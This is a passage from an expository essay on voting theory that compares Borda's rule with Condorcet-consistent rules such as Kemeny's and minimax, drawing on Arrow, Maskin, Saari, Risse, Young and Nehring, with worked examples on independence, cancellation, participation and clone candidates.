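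Most other rules violate independence too. Arrow proved that, with three or more candidates, a rule can satisfy independence only if it produces no valid ranking for some combinations of ballots, sometimes overrides a unanimous preference, or lets one voter dictate the result. He also suggested that anyone who wants a Condorcet winner elected already accepts independence. Gärdenfors quotes this suggestion and proves that electing Condorcet winners conflicts with independence, even in a weaker form that Bengt Hansson had proposed.

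Hansson's condition requires a candidate x to keep its position relative to every other candidate in the collective ranking when voters change their ballots, as long as each voter keeps the same candidates above x and the same candidates below it. According to Gärdenfors's theorem, no rule can meet both this condition and the weak Condorcet condition if there are at least three candidates and three voters.

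The proof starts from the cycle abc, bca, cab. Some candidate must be at the top of the collective ranking, perhaps in a tie. Suppose it is a, and the bca voter then swaps b and c. Candidate a is still last on that ballot, so Hansson's condition keeps it at the top. But the ballots are now abc, cba and cab. Candidate c beats both rivals 2 to 1, so the weak Condorcet condition requires c to be alone at the top. If b or c was at the top instead, a similar swap on the ballot that puts it last leads to the same contradiction.

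Gärdenfors considers the theorem a good reason to turn to rules that use candidates' places on the ballot. But Borda's rule violates Hansson's condition in the same example. All three candidates tie with 3 points before the swap. Afterwards c has 4 and a still has 3, so a is no longer tied for first. The theorem shows that supporters of Condorcet can't appeal to independence as a general principle, but it doesn't show that Borda's rule does any better.

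Rules that follow the majority order still have one advantage. If there is a majority order both before and after a change in the ballots, these rules rank b and c by their own contest each time, so moving a can't affect their order. They break independence only when cycles or ties occur. For example, if one of the three abc voters moves a to the bottom, the ballots become two abc, one bca and two cab. Three voters still prefer b to c, but the contests now form a cycle, and Kemeny's rule ties the ranking a, b, c with c, a, b. Borda's rule breaks independence in the five-voter election without any cycle.

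### What a candidate in between may reveal

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, argues that Arrow's independence condition is stronger than it needs to be for its main purpose, which is to prevent spoilers, candidates who can't win but change who does. In an example based on the 2016 Republican primaries, 40 percent of voters rank Trump first, Kasich second and Rubio third; 35 percent rank Kasich, Trump, Rubio; and 25 percent rank Rubio, Kasich, Trump. Trump wins under plurality, although 60 percent prefer Kasich to him. If Rubio's supporters had ranked Rubio last, Kasich would have won.

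Maskin's modified condition still rules this out. It requires the collective order of x and y to stay the same if every voter keeps them in the same order with the same number of candidates between them. Rubio's supporters have Kasich directly above Trump whether Rubio comes first or last, so moving Rubio can't change the collective order of Kasich and Trump. In the five-voter election, though, moving a from the middle to the bottom of the two cab ballots changes the number of candidates between c and b, so the modified condition allows their collective order to change.

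Maskin argues that a candidate z ranked between x and y should count because a voter who puts z there has, on average, a stronger preference between x and y. He imagines an observer who knows nothing about the candidates and so considers a voter's three levels of satisfaction equally likely to belong to them in any order. If z is between x and y on the ballot, the gap between x and y runs from the voter's highest level to the lowest. If z is above or below both, the gap covers only part of that distance.

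Suppose, for example, that the three levels are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The averages for first, second and third place are then 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The two cab voters prefer c to b by an average of 1/2 each, or 1 in total, while the three abc voters prefer b to c by 1/4 each, or 3/4 in total. Under other assumptions, c stays ahead as long as the average gap between second and third place is less than twice the average gap between first and second. Scoring rules with s above 2/3 put c behind b because they make the gap between second and third more than twice the gap between first and second.

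The modified condition can also settle the order of b and c without any figures for satisfaction. Maskin's argument for elections that use only the three ballots of a cycle works as follows for 15 voters:

1. Start with five ballots each of abc, bca and cab. Renaming a as b, b as c and c as a gives the same ballots again. If the rule treats all voters and candidates alike, b can't be above c, because c would then have to be above a and a above b. For the same reason c can't be above b, so they tie.
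2. Let the five bca voters move a to the top, which makes their ballots abc. Candidate b is still directly above c on them, so under the modified condition b and c still tie.
3. Let one of the ten abc voters move c to the top. If extra support breaks ties, c is now above b.

The result is nine abc ballots and six cab, which is the five-voter election with every ballot tripled.

Maskin's full theorem covers all combinations of strict ballots. It states that Borda's rule is the only one that meets the modified condition, treats all voters equally and all candidates equally, responds to extra support, and satisfies two technical requirements. One is continuity, and the other is that if separate groups produce the same collective ranking without ties, the top candidate in that ranking must also come first when the groups vote together. The proof assumes infinitely many voters, and Maskin leaves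 the finite case open.

Someone who wants b in second place can reject the second step. In the original cycle, c has an indirect claim against b, because c beats a and a beats b. Once the five voters move a to the top, a beats c by 10 to 5 and that claim disappears, so b's direct victory over c can decide their order. Kemeny's rule works this way. Maskin's argument doesn't show that this is mistaken unless one already agrees that the strength of preferences should count. Maskin accepts that some people think preference strength has no place in political elections, but points out that it is central to welfare economics, where the "candidates" are policies.

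### Cancelling ballots

Saari defends Borda's rule by arguing that some sets of ballots should cancel out, without relying on the strength of preferences. Risse (2005) sets out this defence and replies to it in *Why the count de Borda cannot beat the Marquis de Condorcet*. If 45 people support one of two candidates and 40 support the other, we can pair off 40 from each side and let the remaining five decide. Saari proposes that, with more candidates, two kinds of ballot sets should cancel in the same way. One is a pair of opposite ballots, such as abc and cba. The other is a complete cycle, such as abc, bca and cab, which gives each candidate one first place, one second place and one last place.

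Borda's rule is unaffected by removing either kind. Every other scoring rule can change its result when opposite ballots go, and any rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can change its result when cycles go. Condorcet's election with 81 voters, in which A is the Condorcet winner but B has the highest Borda score, contains two kinds of cycle:

| Ballot | Voters | Without ten each of ABC, BCA and CAB | Also without one each of ACB, CBA and BAC |
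|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| A, C, B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C, A, B | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B, A, C | 29 | 29 | 28 |
| B, C, A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 1 | 1 | 0 |

All 48 remaining voters rank C last, and they prefer B to A by 28 to 20. In Saari's view, A was the Condorcet winner only because of ballots that should have had no effect.

The five-voter election has no complete cycle or opposite ballots to remove, but we can also add ballots that cancel. Adding two acb ballots and their opposites, two bca ballots, gives three abc, two acb, two bca and two cab. We can then remove two complete cycles of abc, bca and cab, which leaves one abc ballot and two acb. All three remaining ballots rank a first, and c beats b by 2 to 1. Anyone who accepts both kinds of cancellation therefore has a good reason to put c second.

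Risse accepts cancelling opposite ballots for the sake of argument, but notes that one could object even to that, because abc and cba together may support b as a compromise, and removing them would lose that information. The main objection is to cancelling cycles. Each candidate appears once in each place across abc, bca and cab, but cancelling these ballots removes two votes for a over b and only one for b over a. The other two contests have the same imbalance. In Condorcet's election, cancelling ten such cycles removes 20 votes for A over B and only 10 for B over A.

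Risse instead suggests cancelling any set of ballots that gives equal votes to both sides of every contest. This changes neither Borda's ranking nor Kemeny's. To justify cancelling cycles as well, Saari has to say what the ranking is for. Cycles are neutral if the ranking should reflect each candidate's overall standing on the ballots, but not if it should be the order with the most support in the pairwise contests. Risse denies that any neutral way of looking at the ballots could settle the matter, and thinks both rules are reasonable.

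Saari also objects to relying on pairwise contests because they discard the information that voters are consistent. The ballots abc, bca and cab give the same pairwise table as abc, cba and the votes of a confused person who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a. In the second group, abc and cba cancel, leaving only the confused person's cycle. Saari concludes that pairwise voting treats consistent voters as if they were irrational. Risse agrees that this is a problem for a method that reports a cycle as the group's decision. But Kemeny's rule always produces a ranking, and anyone worried about confused voters can require everyone to submit a ranking, as Borda's rule already does.

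### If there is a right answer

One possible purpose of a vote is to find out which candidates really are better. Young's interpretation of Condorcet treats each ballot as a set of judgments that may be mistaken. It assumes that a correct order exists, that every voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p > 1/2, and that errors are independent. The likelihood of an order then depends only on how many pairwise votes agree with it, and each additional agreeing vote multiplies the likelihood by p/(1 − p). Kemeny's rule chooses the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes, which is therefore the most likely one.

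The following table applies this to the five-voter election, with p = 0.6 and all six orders equally likely before the vote:

| Possible correct order | Pairwise votes in agreement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 11 | 41.9% |
| a, c, b | 10 | 27.9% |
| c, a, b | 9 | 18.6% |
| b, a, c | 6 | 5.5% |
| b, c, a | 5 | 3.7% |
| c, b, a | 4 | 2.4% |

The majority order a, b, c is the most likely order. But if we add the probabilities of the two orders that put each candidate first, candidate a has a 70 percent chance of being the best, c has a 21 percent chance and b has a 9 percent chance. In this election, c is more likely than b to be the best at every p between 1/2 and 1. So a committee that ranks candidates by their chance of being the best should put c, the Condorcet loser, second, as Borda's rule does.

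If a withdraws, the committee's question becomes whether b is better than c. The three orders that put b above c have a total probability of 51 percent when p = 0.6 and 49 percent when p = 0.55, crossing 50 percent at about p = 0.58. Even under Young's assumptions, the ballots barely favour either candidate.

Young also showed that when p is close to 1/2, the candidate with the highest Borda score is most likely to be the best. In that case a candidate's chance of being the best depends almost entirely on how many votes agree, on average, with the orders that put it first. This average is the candidate's Borda score plus an amount that is the same for every candidate. In the table that amount is 2.5, so the Borda scores of 8 for a, 4 for c and 3 for b give averages of 10.5, 6.5 and 5.5.

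How close p must be to 1/2 depends on the election. In Condorcet's example with 81 voters, B is more likely than A to be the best only if p is below about 0.515. If the voters are more reliable than that, the Condorcet winner is the better choice.

The assumptions are also hard to satisfy. Experts who have read the same reports are likely to make the same mistakes, so their errors aren't independent. Most people would also find it easier to compare the best candidate with the worst than with the second best, but p is the same for every pair. And if the voters are expressing tastes or interests, there may be no correct order.

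### When groups combine or voters stay at home

Another objection to Condorcet's approach concerns what happens when groups of voters are combined. If two groups vote separately and at least one candidate wins in both, reinforcement requires the winners of the combined election to be exactly the candidates who won in both groups. Scoring rules satisfy this requirement because points from separate groups add up. Cancelling cycles is a special case, since a cycle on its own produces a complete tie, so adding it to another group shouldn't change who wins.

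Young and Levenglick proved that, with three or more candidates, no rule for choosing winners can satisfy both reinforcement and the strong Condorcet condition. A nine-voter example in *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* extends the conflict to the weak condition. One group casts two ballots each of abc, bca and cab. At least one candidate must win in this group, and we can call it a. The other group casts two acb ballots and one cab, so a is its Condorcet winner. Reinforcement requires a to win when the groups vote together, but c then beats both a and b by 5 to 4.

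The same paper reports that eight voters are enough to make the conflict unavoidable, and that some rules avoid it with seven or fewer. If the rule must also treat all voters alike and all candidates alike, five are enough. Actual failures may be much rarer than these results suggest. The paper cites a calculation by Sophie Heilmaier for three candidates and very large electorates, in which minimax fails for only 0.37 percent of the pairs of elections that have the same winners.

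The conflict concerns rules for choosing winners. Kemeny's rule avoids it by satisfying reinforcement for whole rankings. In the nine-voter example, the best rankings for the first group are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, while the only best ranking for the second is a, c, b. If a counts as a winner in the first group, the groups share a winner, but they share no best ranking, so reinforcement for rankings does not apply. That condition may be more relevant to a committee that needs a full list, though its members might still be surprised that a can win in both groups and lose overall.

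Participation requires that a voter never get a worse result by voting than by staying home. Borda's rule meets this requirement if a fixed order of candidates breaks ties. A new ballot can move y ahead of x only if it ranks y above x, so the voter who casts it prefers the change.

Black's rule can fail this requirement. With four abc ballots, two bca and five cab, the pairwise contests form a cycle, and a wins on Borda scores with 13 points, against 12 for c and 8 for b. If two more voters vote acb, c beats both rivals by 7 to 6 and becomes the Condorcet winner, so these two voters make their favourite, a, lose by voting.

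Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more candidates, every rule that always chooses a single winner and elects Condorcet winners can violate participation. Later work found that 12 is the smallest number of voters for which this can be proved. With three candidates, minimax with a fixed order for breaking ties never violates participation. *Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates* adds that any other single-winner rule that always elects Condorcet winners and satisfies participation must choose one of the minimax winners, provided that doubling every ballot never changes the result.

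Minimax ranks c second in the five-voter election. Kemeny's rule puts a Condorcet loser last, and with three candidates it chooses the same winners as minimax. A group ranking three candidates can therefore have the majority order without the participation problem, at least for first place. With four or more, it has to give up either participation or the guarantee that a Condorcet winner comes first.

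### Adding candidates to change the ranking

Borda's rule is much more exposed to changes in the list of candidates. Suppose that supporters of c nominate several inferior copies of it, and all five voters rank the copies directly below c. With one copy, called c′, the ballots become three abcc′ and two cc′ab. The table shows what happens as the number of copies grows:

| Copies of c | a | c | b |
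|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| 1 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 14 | 14 | 9 |
| 3 | 17 | 19 | 12 |

Each abc voter gives c two points fewer than a, however many copies there are. Each cab voter gives c one point more than a, plus another point for every copy. With three copies, c wins. Borda's rule can't put a Condorcet loser first, but c is no longer a Condorcet loser because it beats its own copies. The copies don't affect the contests among a, b and c, so a rule that follows the majority order still ranks them a, b, c.

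Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, shows that adding enough inferior copies of a candidate can overturn any majority short of unanimity. Suppose 99 voters prefer b to a and one prefers a to b. Under Borda's rule, adding 99 copies of a makes a win if the 99 voters rank the copies below a and the one voter ranks them between a and b.

Risse quotes Michael Dummett's defence of Borda's rule. Dummett argues that the number of candidates a voter ranks between two others is a rough measure of how strongly the voter prefers one to the other. A longer list makes the measure less crude, so new candidates are bound to change some results. He thinks that calling this a fatal defect amounts to assuming that majorities should decide wherever possible, but he took the problem seriously enough to suggest ways of reducing it.

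Dummett's reply works better for new candidates who are really different than for copies. Nehring distinguishes copies from candidates with no known connection to the original. If a copy is the same project with a few pennies thrown away, everyone could have predicted where voters would rank it, so its presence reveals nothing new. But if the added candidates have no known connection to the original, the original's success against them may be a slight reason to think better of it. Maskin's observer couldn't tell the candidates apart, but anyone who recognises a copy knows that its place directly below the original is little evidence of how strong anybody's preferences are.

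Nehring proposes giving no weight to comparisons with any candidate whom all the voters rank below some other candidate. This removes the effect of the copies, because everyone ranks them below c. But if we use the same method to rank all the candidates, c still finishes second in the original election. All five voters there rank b below a, so only comparisons with a and c count. Candidate b has a margin of −5 against a and +1 against c, while c has a margin of −1 against a, so c finishes ahead of b. Its high place comes from the comparison with a, the strongest candidate, and nobody added a to help c.

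The remedy also has a drawback. Nehring proves that if the weights change gradually with the ballots and every candidate with some first places gets some weight, raising the winner on some ballots can make it lose.

The presidential nominations in Kiribati are a real case of padding the list. According to the political scientist Ben Reilly, two of the eight candidates in 1991 were dummies, and members could give these dummies their lower rankings to avoid helping serious rivals. Two of the most popular candidates failed to reach the national vote.

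### Which purposes favour which side

The case for the majority order is strongest when the lower places are used to choose replacements, as they were for the hiring committee. If a turns the job down, Borda's ranking gives it to c because of a candidate who is no longer available, so for this purpose c's second place is a fault. The case is also stronger when nominations are open, because under Borda's rule candidates or their supporters can gain by nominating extra candidates.

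Borda's rule is easier to defend when the ranking should measure how well each candidate does across the whole field, and nobody with a stake in the result controls the list of candidates. A foundation that reports how much support each of a fixed set of proposals received might fairly put c above b, since c won four pairwise votes and b only three. The foundation has to accept that a place on one ballot counts as much as a place on another, and that a voter who ranks something between two proposals probably cares more about the difference than one who ranks them next to each other.

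For a panel judging facts, Kemeny's rule is suitable if the panel wants the most likely complete order and Young's assumptions are roughly right. Borda's rule is suitable if the panel wants only the best candidate and its members are barely more reliable than chance. If several panels vote separately and then combine their votes, a scoring rule will still choose a winner they all share, while Kemeny's rule will still produce a complete ranking they all share.
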